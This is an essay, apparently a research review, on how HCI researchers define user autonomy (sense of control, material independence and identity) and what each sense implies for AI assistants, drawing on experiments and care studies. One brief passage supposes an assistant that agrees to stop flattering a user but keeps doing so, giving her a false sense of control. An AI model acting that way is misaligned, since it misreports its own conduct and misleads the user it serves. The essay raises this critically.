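# Sense of control, material independence and identity: what it means for an AI assistant to preserve its users' autonomy

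## Where the three senses come from

A person is autonomous, or self-governing, to the extent that she directs her life by considerations that are her own. Philosophers have long discussed the idea, and designers of computer systems have worked with it, or with closely related ideas, since at least the 1980s. The companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now appeal to it too.

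Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers, apply the word "autonomy" to at least three things. The first is the *sense of control*, the user's feeling that she caused an action or its result, whether or not she did. The second is *material independence*, her actual power to bring about outcomes and to get by without a given helper. The third is *identity*, which concerns whether outcomes fit her values and how she came to hold them.

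Suppose a student is writing a college application essay with an assistant trained to respect her autonomy. If the developer meant the sense of control, the assistant should offer its changes one at a time and wait for her to accept each one. If the developer meant material independence, the assistant should perhaps explain how to fix a weak paragraph instead of drafting for her, because she will have to write without it later. If the developer meant identity, the assistant should find out what mattered to her before it proposes any theme, since a ready-made theme may crowd out the one she would have found. These instructions compete, because approving each change does not improve her writing skill, while an assistant that refuses to draft may protect that skill but leave her feeling thwarted. Some evidence supports the worry about identity. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 HCI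 papers, includes a study in which Fitzsimons and colleagues found that American adolescents wrote less personally meaningful application essays with a language model than on their own, although the students thought the AI-generated essays were of higher quality.

The ambiguity has practical consequences because developers write such instructions down. A *specification* is a written statement of how an AI assistant should behave, which its developer uses to train or test it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes one called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a target that staff train models toward and evaluate them against, usually set zero to three months ahead of what current models do. Anthropic uses a comparable document, which it calls a constitution, to train Claude. OpenAI gives autonomy as a reason for one of its main design choices.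 It wants its models to follow a ranked chain of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, rather than choose which instructions to obey based on a view of what is good for society, because "we value human autonomy and intellectual freedom". The context suggests that OpenAI means people's freedom to decide what they use the model for, but the passage doesn't specify this. The same essay contains a good argument for specifying which sense is meant, which is that "the cost of ambiguity increases" as models become more capable and more widely used.

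### Autonomy and agency

HCI papers often treat "autonomy" and "agency" as one idea. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) traces the words to different roots. "Autonomy" joins the Greek *autos*, self, to *nomos*, custom or law. "Agency" comes from the Latin *agere*, to set in motion or to do. So agency means acting and causing things to happen, and autonomy means governing oneself. A clerk who stamps forms all day under orders has plenty of agency but may have little autonomy. A patient who has chosen an operation may have plenty of autonomy but little agency while lying still as surgeons perform it.

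Bennett and colleagues concede that autonomy and agency are not always easy to separate in everyday life, and they cite a definition by Peters and colleagues on which autonomy consists partly in "feeling agency". *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a paper on whether users can revise a direction they gave an assistant earlier, still defines the two together, as users' capacity to exercise control, pursue goals they endorse and shape their relationships with technology. Yet it also recognizes that a user who has the final choice over whether to use an AI-generated text does not by that choice alone control the action that the text sets going, a distinction that a joint definition tends to blur.

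Engineers also speak of the autonomy of machines. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to operate without user involvement. A requirement to preserve users' autonomy does not cover the agent's, and more autonomy for the agent can mean less for the user.

### A review of 161 papers

The three names come from the abstract of the 2023 review, where Bennett and colleagues write that researchers use autonomy and agency for phenomena "pertaining to sense-of-control, material independence, and identity". In May 2022 they searched the abstracts and keywords of six HCI publication venues for the two words and found 207 papers to consider for the review. They excluded 46 that did not discuss human agency or autonomy, such as one on calibrating autonomous braking systems in cars, leaving 161 papers from 1990 to 2022.

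The first author read 77 papers closely, marked passages with 466 distinct codes, and grouped these into seven categories with his colleagues' help. He then applied the categories to all 161 papers. A second member of the team independently coded 13 of them, and the two settled their differences by discussion. The counts therefore depend largely on one reader's judgement. They also draw mostly on one conference, CHI, which supplied 169 of the original 207 papers, and the search took place half a year before ChatGPT's release.

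Only 58 of the 161 papers explicitly defined autonomy or agency, and some of the definitions were thin, such as "a sense of freedom and autonomy to play the game as desired". Bennett and colleagues could infer the meaning from surrounding statements in another 47 papers, but in 55 it was unclear or changed within the paper. In a study of cooperative games, for example, Gonçalves and colleagues first tied agency to making decisions and contrasted it with being a mere "executor" of another player's orders. They later reported that the players who gave the orders wanted "more agency in the action", by which they meant shooting monsters and rescuing people. The same confusion can arise with AI assistants, because a user who delegates work is in the position of the player who gives the orders.

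Bennett and colleagues found four distinctions beneath the loose usage, which they call aspects. Most of the papers relied on these distinctions without stating them. A single paper could fall under several headings, so the counts overlap.

*Self-causality and identity* has the most subdivisions of any aspect. Causality divides into *execution*, or carrying out a task (122 papers), and *decision*, or choosing what is to be done (99). Identity divides into *self-congruence*, where the outcome fits the user's values and goals whatever part she played in producing it (41), and *self-construction*, the effect on her values, goals and identity (24). Of the 161 papers, 159 dealt with causality and only 54 with identity.

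A separate aspect distinguishes *material* autonomy, what a person can do or bring about (113 papers), from *experiential* autonomy, what she feels (79). Eighty papers covered only the material side and 46 only the experiential. The other 33, about a fifth of the total, discussed both and so could have identified cases where a person's sense of autonomy didn't match what she could do. The review also sorts papers by *time-scale*, into interactions of a few seconds or less (13), episodes of up to a few hours (113), and life over days or longer (77). The remaining aspect is whether a paper emphasizes *independence* from other people (50) or *interdependence* with them (54).

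Bennett and colleagues do not match the three names in their abstract to these four aspects one by one. A rough match looks like this:

| Sense | What it means | Where it falls in the scheme | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of control | The user feels she is the author of an action or its result | Experiential; execution and decision | 79 experiential |
| Material independence | The user has real power over outcomes and can get by without a given helper | Material; execution and decision; independence | 113 material, 50 independence |
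| Identity | Outcomes fit the user's values; the way she forms those values | Self-congruence; self-construction | 41 and 24 |

The fit is loose in places. The experiential papers include many on video games, where researchers asked players how free they felt as well as how much in control. Time-scale has no row of its own because it applies to every row, and it can reverse a judgement about whether something supports autonomy. In one study in the review, people with mild cognitive impairment accepted vetoes on risky websites so that they could keep browsing independently in the longer run. In another, people blocked their own access to digital distractions to pursue long-term goals. An assistant that always followed users' immediate wishes would have failed both groups.

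The label "material independence" is more confusing because it combines having real influence with not needing help. The same paper's introduction refers only to "the *material* influence we have on a situation", and its analysis lists independence as a separate aspect. Separate terms make the distinction clearer. *Effective control* means that the user's decisions determine what happens, with or without help. *Self-sufficiency* is the ability to do the thing without the assistant. An executive who dictates every letter to a secretary has effective control over her correspondence even if she cannot type. A skilled typist whose employer rewrites all her letters is self-sufficient but has little control over them. The difference matters to HCI research, since the largest group of papers in the review (33) dealt with ageing and accessibility. Bennett and colleagues nonetheless found that authors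 often treated "autonomy" as another word for "independence", a habit that Güldenpfennig and colleagues had already criticised in a study of people with multiple sclerosis. For an assistant, the two goals can conflict, because effective control calls for doing exactly what the user asks, while self-sufficiency calls for leaving the task to her so that she keeps the ability.

Identity is ambiguous in the same way, though less so. The review's introduction refers to "the *experience* that outcomes are congruent with one's values", whereas the coding scheme refers only to outcomes in line with the user's values and goals. These can differ because people can be wrong about whether an outcome serves what they care about.

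Vague talk of autonomy can also do harm. People associate the word with human rights and well-being, even when a company uses it for something much smaller, such as a feature that makes a product more appealing. Bennett and colleagues warn that vague claims of autonomy support can "serve as cover for exploitative or manipulative practices". Their main example is a study by Bakewell and colleagues of a mobile workforce under remote performance management. The employer gave workers freedom to schedule tasks and make decisions, but this freedom came with extra stress, unaccounted labour and skipped toilet breaks. In other cases, organisations gave users a "voice" and used the appearance of inclusion to legitimise goals they already had. Bennett and colleagues propose stating which aspect of autonomy is at issue and claiming only the outcomes that could plausibly follow from it on the time-scale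 studied. The same approach would suit a developer who advertises an assistant as respecting autonomy because it often asks for confirmation.

They considered replacing the broad word "autonomy" with several narrower ones, but decided against it. They argue that concepts such as emotion and socio-economic status also cover many things, and researchers still find them useful for communicating and for spotting important questions. They think the larger problem is that researchers who use the word do not coordinate. They found papers on digital fabrication, internet-connected devices and accessible technology that all dealt with balancing decision and execution when people delegate, and they saw missed opportunities for these communities to learn from one another. They would like autonomy to become a *boundary object*, a concept flexible enough for different communities to use in their own ways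 but stable enough to remain recognisably the same. They acknowledge that this can fail, as it did with "resilience" in sustainability research, where the communities' understandings did not overlap in the ways that mattered.

This is a good reason for a research field to keep the broad word, but a weaker one for a specification to rely on it. Researchers can work out a shared meaning over years of argument, while a developer who tests an assistant against a sentence in the specification has to decide whether each response complies.

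### Later reviews

Reviews published since then bear out the complaint about definitions. They agree less on where to draw the lines.

Voysey, Vizgirda and colleagues (2026), in *Agency in Child–AI Interaction*, examined 25 HCI studies of children using or imagining AI systems. Nine of the studies (36 per cent) formally defined agency, autonomy or empowerment, the same share as in the 2023 review, which covered many more studies. Where definitions were missing, the reviewers looked at the words used alongside the term. Some authors wrote of agency as something children already have and may "lose", others as something they "develop". The choice affects design, because the idea that children can lose agency suggests removing whatever gets in their way, while the idea that they develop it suggests teaching and support.

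Voysey and colleagues sort the evidence by whether children act on themselves, the system or the wider environment. A child who rejects a coding suggestion with "No, that's not my idea!" exercises agency over the system, which is close to effective control. Young people who propose changes to how their school is run exercise agency over the environment, which doesn't clearly fit any of the three senses. The reviewers also found that control was easiest to see when children resisted. One child copied out an AI-generated story, saying they liked it and saw no reason to change it, and it was unclear whether the child had approved the story or merely given in.

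Research on robots shows a sharper split. Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2025), in *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction*, found 22 empirical studies, divided into two camps with almost no contact between them. Autonomy researchers mostly used questionnaires based on self-determination theory, which holds that people need to feel that they act willingly and endorse what they do. Researchers on the sense of agency mostly used a laboratory measure based on how people judge short intervals of time. Perceived control appeared in both camps, but only the autonomy questionnaires included questions about being oneself and acting in line with one's true self. This supports distinguishing identity from the sense of control.

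The robot studies measured what participants felt or reported, so material independence is almost absent from them. Two of the studies also define autonomy in ways that conflict over whether it can include help from others. Serholt and colleagues, who had children tutor a robot, defined it as the tutor's ability to fulfil the role without outside help, and measured it with a questionnaire. Coghlan and colleagues, writing about companion robots for older people, defined it as the ability to make decisions with input and support from others. Comparing the two results on "autonomy" would therefore mean comparing self-sufficiency with something closer to supported decision-making.

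Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025), in *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, reviewed 134 papers on people creating things with AI and drew a different distinction, between agency and control. They define agency as intentionally starting an action and experiencing oneself as directing its outcome, and control as the commands and mechanisms that carry out the intention. They object that the aspects in the 2023 review "do not readily map to concrete control mechanisms", which is fair if the aim is to design an interface. Their own scheme records who has the authority to decide, whether that authority is fixed or shifts during the work, and whether it covers the whole workflow or single details. These distinctions refine the idea of effective control but don't address whether the finished work fits its maker's values. This may be partly because the review excluded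 95 papers that discussed agency or co-creation at a conceptual, philosophical or ethical level without a concrete design. Their definition of agency also combines starting an action with feeling in charge of it, so it cannot by itself identify users who feel in charge but lack influence.

The closest match to the three senses is in *AI-Mediated Self*, which started from a different question, how HCI researchers define the self. It lists risks to agency and autonomy in 72 of its 102 papers and divides them into "material autonomy", the real authority to decide and the practical capacity to use it, and "perceived autonomy", the subjective sense of meaningful freedom. It puts risks to identity, authorship and self-perception in a separate category, found in 62 papers. The review's search terms included "agency" and "identity" but not "autonomy", so it is some evidence that the distinctions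 don't just come from one team's coding. However, one author applied the final codebook here too, and the team did not calculate how well independent coders would agree.

The main difference is that this scheme treats identity as separate from autonomy rather than part of it. That makes sense if autonomy means being in control, but it is harder to defend if autonomy means directing one's life by considerations that are one's own. A student with full authority over her essay, and all the skill to write it, could still be telling a story whose values came from an assistant.

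## Sense of control: the feeling of being the author of what happens

A person who presses a switch and sees a lamp come on usually feels that she turned it on. She may feel this even if someone in the next room did it, or not feel it even though her own press did. This feeling is the sense of control, which cognitive neuroscientists call the *sense of agency*. *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) brought neuroscientists' ways of measuring it into human-computer interaction (HCI).

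Designers wanted users to feel in control long before anyone in the field measured the feeling this way. Ben Shneiderman's 1985 rules for interface design tell designers to support an "internal locus of control" because, he says, users strongly want to feel in charge. But an interface could make users feel in charge while ignoring some of what they asked for.

### Causing and endorsing

People who talk about "feeling autonomous" often conflate the feeling of causing something with the feeling of endorsing it. A cashier who hands money to a robber feels that she is moving her own arm, but she doesn't endorse what she is doing. A passenger asleep on a night train endorses the journey but has no sense of driving the train. Users of AI assistants can be in either position. An employee whose company makes her approve every step an assistant takes may feel that she causes each step and still resent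 the arrangement. Someone who gladly leaves her holiday bookings to an assistant may endorse the result without feeling that she produced it.

Self-Determination Theory, a theory of motivation developed by the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, counts autonomy, competence and relatedness (connection with others) as basic psychological needs. Autonomy here means acting willingly and endorsing what one does. According to Glawe and colleagues, someone whose need for autonomy goes unmet feels conflict and pressure. Autonomy in this sense doesn't require independence from other people. An employee can feel autonomous while following clear orders if she trusts her employer and shares the employer's goals.

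The feeling of causing is the sense of control proper, while the feeling of endorsement belongs closer to identity.

### How researchers measure the two feelings

The simplest way to find out whether people feel they caused something is to ask them. Researchers typically have participants rate on a seven-point scale, for example, how much control they felt, or how strongly they felt that their tap made a spacecraft on the screen fire. Ratings are easy to collect and suit almost any task, but people tend to take credit for good results regardless of who produced them.

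In 2002, Haggard and colleagues found that when people deliberately do something that has a result, the action and the result seem closer together in time than they are. This effect is called *intentional binding*. When someone else or a machine moves a person's finger, the gap tends to seem longer than it is. Many researchers therefore treat the amount of shrinkage as an indirect measure of the sense of control, which avoids having to ask people about it.

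In the standard version, the participant watches a small clock whose single hand goes round every 2,560 milliseconds (ms), and reports where the hand was when she pressed a button or heard a beep. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the beep comes 250 ms after the press. On average, she reports a press 10 ms late when no beep follows it, and a beep 10 ms late when she didn't cause it. These baselines show how accurately she reads the clock. When her press does cause the beep, she reports the press 35 ms late and the beep 35 ms early. Compared with the baselines, the press has moved 25 ms later and the beep 45 ms earlier, so total binding is 70 ms and the 250 ms gap seems to her like 180 ms.

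In a quicker version, *interval estimation*, there is no clock, and the participant guesses the length of the gap. If she judges a 400 ms gap to be 380 ms, her error is −20 ms. More negative errors suggest a stronger feeling of having caused the result. Researchers consider this method less robust, but it works in tasks where people need to look at something else.

Ratings and binding may measure different things. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) distinguishes the *feeling of agency*, which is immediate and comes before reflection, from the *judgement of agency*, a considered view about who did what. Binding is supposed to track the feeling, and a rating records the judgement.

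Researchers measure endorsement with questionnaires from Self-Determination Theory. In the widely used Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale, people rate how true it is that they feel choice and freedom in what they undertake and that their decisions reflect what they really want. Separate items cover frustration, such as feeling forced to do things they wouldn't choose. The items don't cover whether the person caused a particular event, so a high score doesn't show that she felt in control of a device. She can also show strong binding when using a device she doesn't want to use.

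The answer can also depend on which level of a user's experience researchers ask about. METUX, a framework Peters and colleagues built on the theory, distinguishes between her experience of the interface, the task, the behaviour the technology encourages and her life as a whole. She might feel free while using an app's interface but still wish she could stop using the app.

### What help from a computer does to the feeling

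Coyle and colleagues tested whether people still feel responsible for a result when a computer helps them reach it. Twenty-four participants used a mouse to hit whichever of two targets they liked, while software pulled the pointer towards the nearest one. Each hit produced a beep after a short delay, which participants then estimated. They did this 36 times at each of four levels of help.

| Help | What the computer did | Mean error in estimating the delay |
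|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | −16.78 ms |
| Mild | Pulled the pointer gently while the mouse was moving | −16.32 ms |
| Medium | Pulled harder, again only while the mouse was moving | 9.93 ms |
| High | Carried the pointer to the target even if the mouse stopped | 4.53 ms |

Mild help made almost no difference, even though participants' comments suggested they had noticed it. The error rose by about 26 ms between mild and medium help, a statistically significant change, and then levelled off. Coyle and colleagues had expected users' sense of control to decline gradually. They suggest there may be a tipping point up to which a computer can help without weakening it.

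The evidence for the tipping point comes from four settings of one algorithm, and the overall difference between the four levels of help only just reached statistical significance. The experiment is still useful because participants chose the target every time, and the software was very unlikely to misread their choice. Their decisions determined the result at every level of help, yet their sense of having caused it seems to have weakened.

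A flight simulator study by Berberian and colleagues, reviewed by Limerick and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. Participants had to resolve conflicts with other aircraft under levels of automation that ranged from full manual control to only watching. The more the computer did, the longer the gap between keypress and feedback seemed. In this study, though, participants did have less to do and decide as automation increased, so the drop in their sense of control was partly accurate.

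Help doesn't always have this effect. Kumar and Srinivasan varied how much control people had over a joystick while they tried to hit targets. Binding fell as the computer took over more of the movement on failed attempts, but it did not follow that pattern on successful ones. In later work they found that when people had control at the level of the goal, their control over the detailed movements made no difference to their sense of agency. If that holds for larger tasks, a user could leave much of the execution to an assistant and still feel like the author, as long as she sets the goal and sees it achieved.

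### When a machine starts the movement

The clearest cases of people feeling in control without being in control come from electrical muscle stimulation, in which a device sends a small current through the skin to make a muscle contract. In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) used it to move people's fingers before they could do so themselves. Twelve participants tapped a target on a touchscreen as soon as it appeared. On each trial, the device fired at a random moment between 200 ms before the target appeared and 400 ms after. Participants then rated the tap from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

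When the current arrived at about the same moment as the target, the average rating was 1.25. When it arrived about 300 ms later, the average was 6.81, but by then the device saved no time. Between these extremes, ratings averaged 5.13 when the device made the tap up to 80 ms earlier than the participant would have alone, and 1.89 when it made the tap 160 ms earlier. One participant said of their top ratings, "I did not notice that I was moved by the EMS" (the stimulation).

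A second study with twelve new participants tested what the feeling depended on. Participants gave an average rating of 1.1 when they relaxed and let the device move the finger, and significantly higher ratings when they meant to tap and the device fired at the favourable moment, 160 ms after the target appeared. The finger tapped no faster when they meant to tap than when they relaxed, which suggests that the device rather than the participant set the timing. Participants seem to have experienced the movement as their own because it matched what they were about to do.

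The paper's title promises faster reactions "Without Compromising Agency", which is too strong. On the curve that Kasahara and colleagues fitted to all the ratings, the sense of agency has already fallen to half its range at a gain of about 78 ms. In the second study, participants also rated their agency lower than when they moved on their own and felt only a harmless tingle. The experiments do show that people can feel they did something that a machine would have made happen anyway, so long as they wanted it to happen.

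An AI system that predicts what its user is about to want could exploit the same gap, or a designer could try to close it. In *Myo Action* (Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), the user's own muscle signals trigger the stimulation. She starts the movement herself, and the device detects its first electrical signs and then contracts the muscle faster than she could.

### Whether the measures agree

If binding and ratings measured the same feeling, they should rise and fall together. Bergström, Knibbe and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of Agency and User Experience*, tested this with three ways of giving the same simple input: pressing a button, tapping a touchpad and tapping one's own forearm, where a sensor picked up the vibration. In the binding experiment (21 participants analysed), binding was 96 ms for the forearm, 54 ms for the button and 41 ms for the touchpad. Coyle and colleagues had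 earlier found a similar advantage for skin, with 109 ms against 43 ms for a button.

Another 42 people then used the three devices to shoot at flying saucers in a three-minute game and answered questions about how it felt. They rated tapping the forearm higher than using the touchpad on all three questions about control, as the binding results would predict. But they rated the button higher than the forearm on the question about the degree of control, and the other two questions showed no significant difference between the forearm and the button.

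The likely reason is that they played better with the button. They hit 96 per cent of the targets with it and 92 per cent with the forearm, a difference of about three misses per game. Players with higher hit rates also tended to report more control, though the correlation was weak. Bergström and colleagues conclude that neither measure is good enough alone. Since different people took part in the two experiments, the researchers couldn't check whether those with the strongest binding also felt most in control.

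Binding also has problems. Other researchers have found it when people merely watch an action, and some have found no correlation between binding and ratings. Nagai and colleagues (2024) found both problems in *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding*. In their first experiment, with 48 participants, the tone seemed to come at least 57 ms early in every condition, including one in which participants felt a tingle that neither moved the finger nor caused the tone. Only the perceived time of the action distinguished deliberate presses from involuntary ones. In their second experiment, with 17 participants, people gave high ratings to presses they had made themselves while feeling a harmless tingle, but the perceived time of those presses did not shift significantly. Binding may partly reflect the expectation that one event will follow another, which people can have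 without feeling that they are the cause.

### Settings that do nothing

In the *false setting* case, a user moves a slider that isn't connected to anything and believes it works. Similarly, some pedestrian-crossing buttons and "close door" buttons in lifts have no effect. Facebook once offered a setting that appeared to restrict a user's data to friends, but the company still shared the data with outside apps those friends used. A lawsuit and a five-billion-dollar settlement followed.

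In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) used interviews and an online experiment to study such settings in social media feeds. One control, a slider, was supposed to adjust how popular the posts in a Twitter feed were, but it shuffled them at random. People were more satisfied with a feed when it came with controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often took responsibility for the mismatch.

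Some of the same researchers later found a smaller effect in a larger sample. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) had 762 American adults browse a Twitter feed with a working slider, a fake one or none. The fake slider raised satisfaction only slightly, and only among people who used it. A follow-up with 123 Twitter users gave the same result. Hsu and colleagues think expectation best explains the effect, since people who expect the slider to improve the feed are more likely to use it and then to see an improvement. The results did not fit the other explanations they considered, such as the pleasure of clicking or the comfort of having a control available.

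Researchers also disagree about whether having a choice gives people a false sense of control. Coyle and colleagues cite research in which people bet more when they started a gamble themselves, although the odds were the same. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, in which being able to choose rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they wanted unless it actually improved their chances. Giving people a false sense of control is possible, but it may be harder than the early studies implied.

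Assistants could easily give users a false sense of control, because their answers vary so much. If a user tells an assistant to stop flattering her, and it says it will but nothing changes, she may need many conversations to find out. In the meantime, she could assume that each compliment means she wrote something good.

### Writing and working with an AI assistant

In the binding experiments, people tap or click and a result follows within a second or so. In a simple button task, binding disappeared when the result came more than 650 ms after the press, although it survived at 2,250 ms in the flight simulator. An assistant may take minutes to draft a report. Bergström and colleagues also point out that binding tasks need single, separate inputs and often more than 20 minutes of concentration per condition, so researchers can't build them into an activity like typing.

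The main way to find out whether a writer feels that she wrote an AI-assisted text is therefore to ask her, but her answer may depend on how well the text turned out. If a few extra hits in a video game can make people feel more in control, a polished essay might do the same for a student who contributed little to it. Fitzsimons and colleagues' study of application essays shows that perceived quality and personal meaning can differ widely. In a good study, researchers would ask the writer separately whether she felt that she directed the text, whether it feels like hers and whether she is pleased with it, and compare her answers with a record of who wrote what.

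"Ownership" also means something different in the two settings. In the game experiment it meant that the input device felt like part of the player's body, so tapping the forearm unsurprisingly scored far higher than pressing the button. For a writer it means that the text feels like her own. She could feel this about a paragraph she never typed, if it said exactly what she had been trying to say, and not feel it about one she had typed from dictation.

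Research on everyday software shows that people don't always prefer the design that most strengthens their sense of control. In *Am I in Control?*, Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026) tested changes to the TikTok video feed meant to increase users' sense of agency. Participants liked the version that divided the endless scroll into pages best, though its measured effects were relatively subtle. The researchers describe a tension between how well such changes work and how intrusive they feel. An assistant that often asks for confirmation could face the same tension.

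A *silent agent* is an assistant that does what its user would have wanted without asking. It reschedules her meetings, answers routine messages and reorders her medication. She keeps a good deal of control because she can stop or undo any of it. But she may still feel like a bystander, since she formed no intention just before each action. The muscle-stimulation experiments suggest that a matching intention lets people claim a movement as their own. Asking her each morning what she wants done might restore some of her sense of control without making her approve every step. This hypothesis would need testing, because it extends results about goals and finger taps to a much longer task.

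### Whether the feeling matters in itself

HCI researchers often take the value of autonomy and agency for granted. In their review, Bennett and colleagues found 57 papers that left this value implicit or unclear. Another 90 valued autonomy or agency for its benefits to users, such as better health or less stress, and 21 treated it as good in itself. In one of these 21 papers, Lukoff and colleagues write that "sense of agency matters in its own right", because feeling in control of one's actions is integral to autonomy, which Self-Determination Theory counts as a basic human need.

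There is substantial evidence that people need autonomy. According to Glawe and colleagues, studies across many cultures have linked satisfying this need to well-being, even among people who don't particularly desire autonomy. Researchers have found no point at which people have had enough of it, and frustration of the need predicts ill-being.

But Lukoff and colleagues use evidence about endorsement to draw a conclusion about the feeling of being in control. That inference holds only if people can't endorse their actions as their own without also feeling that they caused them, which Glawe and colleagues describe as an open question. The contented user who leaves her bookings to an assistant looks like a counterexample, although a defender could reply that she feels in control of the decision to delegate.

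A more basic objection is that the feeling of control is valuable only as evidence, like the reading on a fuel gauge. Drivers want the gauge to read "full" because they want fuel in the tank, and a gauge stuck on "full" is no use to them. Most users would probably object if they found out that a slider was fake, even though it would have done them a small favour if the feeling were good in itself. The fake slider would also leave them worse off, because people who believe they have already fixed a problem stop looking for a solution. Vaccaro's participants even blamed themselves for the slider's failures. Hsu and colleagues accept that this kind of deception might be justified in rare cases, such as ignoring requests for more dieting videos from a user with an eating disorder. But their defence relies on protecting her health and on the likelihood that she would approve, not on the value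 of feeling in control.

The gauge comparison explains what is wrong with a false feeling of control better than it explains what is wrong with a missing one. Some people with schizophrenia feel that an outside force moves their limbs. Coyle and colleagues quote a patient who could see his or her fingers pick up a pen but felt no control over them. That experience can be deeply disabling, and a treatment that removed it would be worth having even if the patient's movements stayed the same. A feeling of control may also have practical uses. *Preserving Agency During Electrical Muscle Stimulation Training Speeds up Reaction Time* (Kasahara, Takada and colleagues, 2021) found that people who trained with stimulation that preserved their sense of agency still reacted 8.1 ms faster just after the device came off.

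It seems reasonable, then, to treat losing the feeling of control as a harm even when the user still has control, but not to treat a false feeling of control as a benefit that could make up for lost control. This is a reason for the silent agent to involve the user more, at least if she minds being a bystander. The false setting can be fixed by making the slider work or removing it.

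## Material independence: real influence and the ability to manage without help

A working slider gives its user real influence over her feed, whether or not she feels in control. Material independence combines this influence, called *effective control*, with *self-sufficiency*, the ability to manage without help. People in care often have one without the other. A paralysed resident may get exactly the dinner she describes to a carer, while a resident who could cook for herself may have no say in what she eats.

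### Deciding and carrying out

Researchers on long-term care have used a similar distinction since the 1980s, because many people in care can make decisions but can't carry them out. In *Autonomy in Long Term Care* (1988), the ethicist Bart Collopy described six polarities within autonomy and warned that overlooking them can lead to conflicts in care. The best known is between *decisional autonomy*, the ability to make choices, and *executional autonomy*, the ability to carry them out.

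People who confuse needing help with being unable to decide may stop listening to someone because she has become frail. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Maitland, 2012) describes an 83-year-old widow who has broken her hip and lives alone with two cats in a cluttered flat. She refuses both of her nurse's suggestions, more hours of help or a move to assisted living. Collopy cautioned that carers too often take "physical frailty as cognitive frailty" and overrule people who are able to decide. Maitland thinks hospitals handle this worst. After a patient has made one treatment decision after another, a doctor who may never have seen her out of bed may tell her that she can't go home.

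Even professionals in the same field use the word "autonomy" differently. In interviews for *Older adult health and primary care*, a nurse described it as shopping, paying bills and showering without depending on anyone. A geriatrician said that a patient who depends physically on someone else still has autonomy if she can decide what happens in her life.

Disabled activists had already taken the geriatrician's side. In the 1960s Ed Roberts, who was almost completely paralysed by polio, and other disabled students in Berkeley, California, started what became the independent living movement. They wanted to hire and direct their own attendants instead of living under hospital rules. To them, independence meant running their own lives with as much help as they needed. Advocates often compared a person who gets help, dresses in fifteen minutes and leaves for work to one who spends two hours dressing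 alone and then stays at home.

The *assisted decider* is a disabled person who makes every decision herself and relies on an AI assistant to carry them all out. By the independent living movement's standard, she is independent. A developer who tried to protect her autonomy by making her do more herself would take time and energy she wants for other things.

When someone needs help, her control depends on how her helper behaves. For *How older adults with physical impairments maintain their autonomy in nursing homes* (van Loon, Janssen and colleagues, 2023), one researcher shadowed 17 residents of two Dutch care units during morning care, meals and activities. Residents could maintain their autonomy only when staff, family or friends responded to signals of what they needed. One woman with aphasia, which impairs speech, had handed decisions over to her husband, who spent most of each day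 with her. The study shows that a resident's decision has no effect until someone notices it and acts on it, but it is too small to show how often help fails.

*Developing a person-centred care environment aiming to enhance the autonomy* (van Loon, Janssen and colleagues, 2023) describes a Dutch care organisation that replaced the word "autonomy" with "ownership". The organisation reasoned that other people can limit or override a resident's autonomy, but she will always own her life. The sentiment is kind, but the new word is less useful, because if nobody can take ownership away, staff can't use the idea to notice when they have taken something away.

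Doing a task oneself can also matter for its own sake. One wish recorded in *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents’ Experiences* is to "make my bed myself", which even an excellent bed-making service would not fulfil. Several papers in the review by Bennett and colleagues suggest that people have less agency when they make decisions but don't help carry them out. In supported living, doing things for oneself helped people keep their sense of self. People who relied on communication aids or intelligent systems to carry out their decisions lost some flexibility, probably because they had to foresee more of what they would want when giving an instruction than if they were doing the task and could change course halfway through. An assistant could reduce this loss by working in stages and letting the user redirect it.

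### From independence to "sovereignty"

*From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (Jang, Carrington and Begel, 2026) proposes a new goal for assistive technology. Its analysis of 90 papers from 2011 to 2025 on the social side of assistive technology found that researchers frequently equated autonomy with independence, and so considered a device successful if people could use it without help. One smartwatch system, meant to promote children's autonomy, reduced parents' involvement even when the children preferred to work with their parents.

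Jang and colleagues would replace the question "Can they do it?" with "Do they get to decide?" Their goal is *relational sovereignty*, a disabled person's recognised authority to choose when to act alone, when to act with others, and on what terms. The word "sovereignty" comes from Indigenous movements for self-government. It requires other people and institutions to uphold a person's choice as well as let her make it. On their account, a person who stutters has autonomy if she gets a chance to speak in a video meeting, but she has sovereignty only if the group and the platform also enforce fair turn-taking, so that faster speakers can't push her aside.

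Their matrix combines two questions, whether a person acts with or without direct human help and whether she has authority over the terms:

| | Others set the terms | The person sets the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Without direct human help | People who don't use their voice must adapt to virtual-reality platforms built around speech | People with chronic illness can withdraw to rest without forfeiting future support |
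| With other people | Families wait months for an insurer to approve a child's device | People who stutter design meeting tools, such as an "I'm not done" signal, that make others wait |

The matrix shows that independence can be forced on someone and that help can be freely chosen. Jang and colleagues conclude that dependence means having someone else dictate the terms, rather than relating to others in a particular way. Everyone in the left-hand column is therefore dependent, including people who act alone.

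This works well for effective control but less well for self-sufficiency. Because the top row covers anyone who operates without direct *human* help, a user who relied on an AI assistant for everything would count as independent. She could also have chosen every term of the arrangement and still be helpless if the company that runs the assistant went bankrupt. Jang and colleagues class people whose support lapses as having lost authority over the terms. But a developer would want to know who is at risk before the support lapses, which means asking what each user could do without it as well as whether they get to decide.

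### Why a final yes or no is not enough

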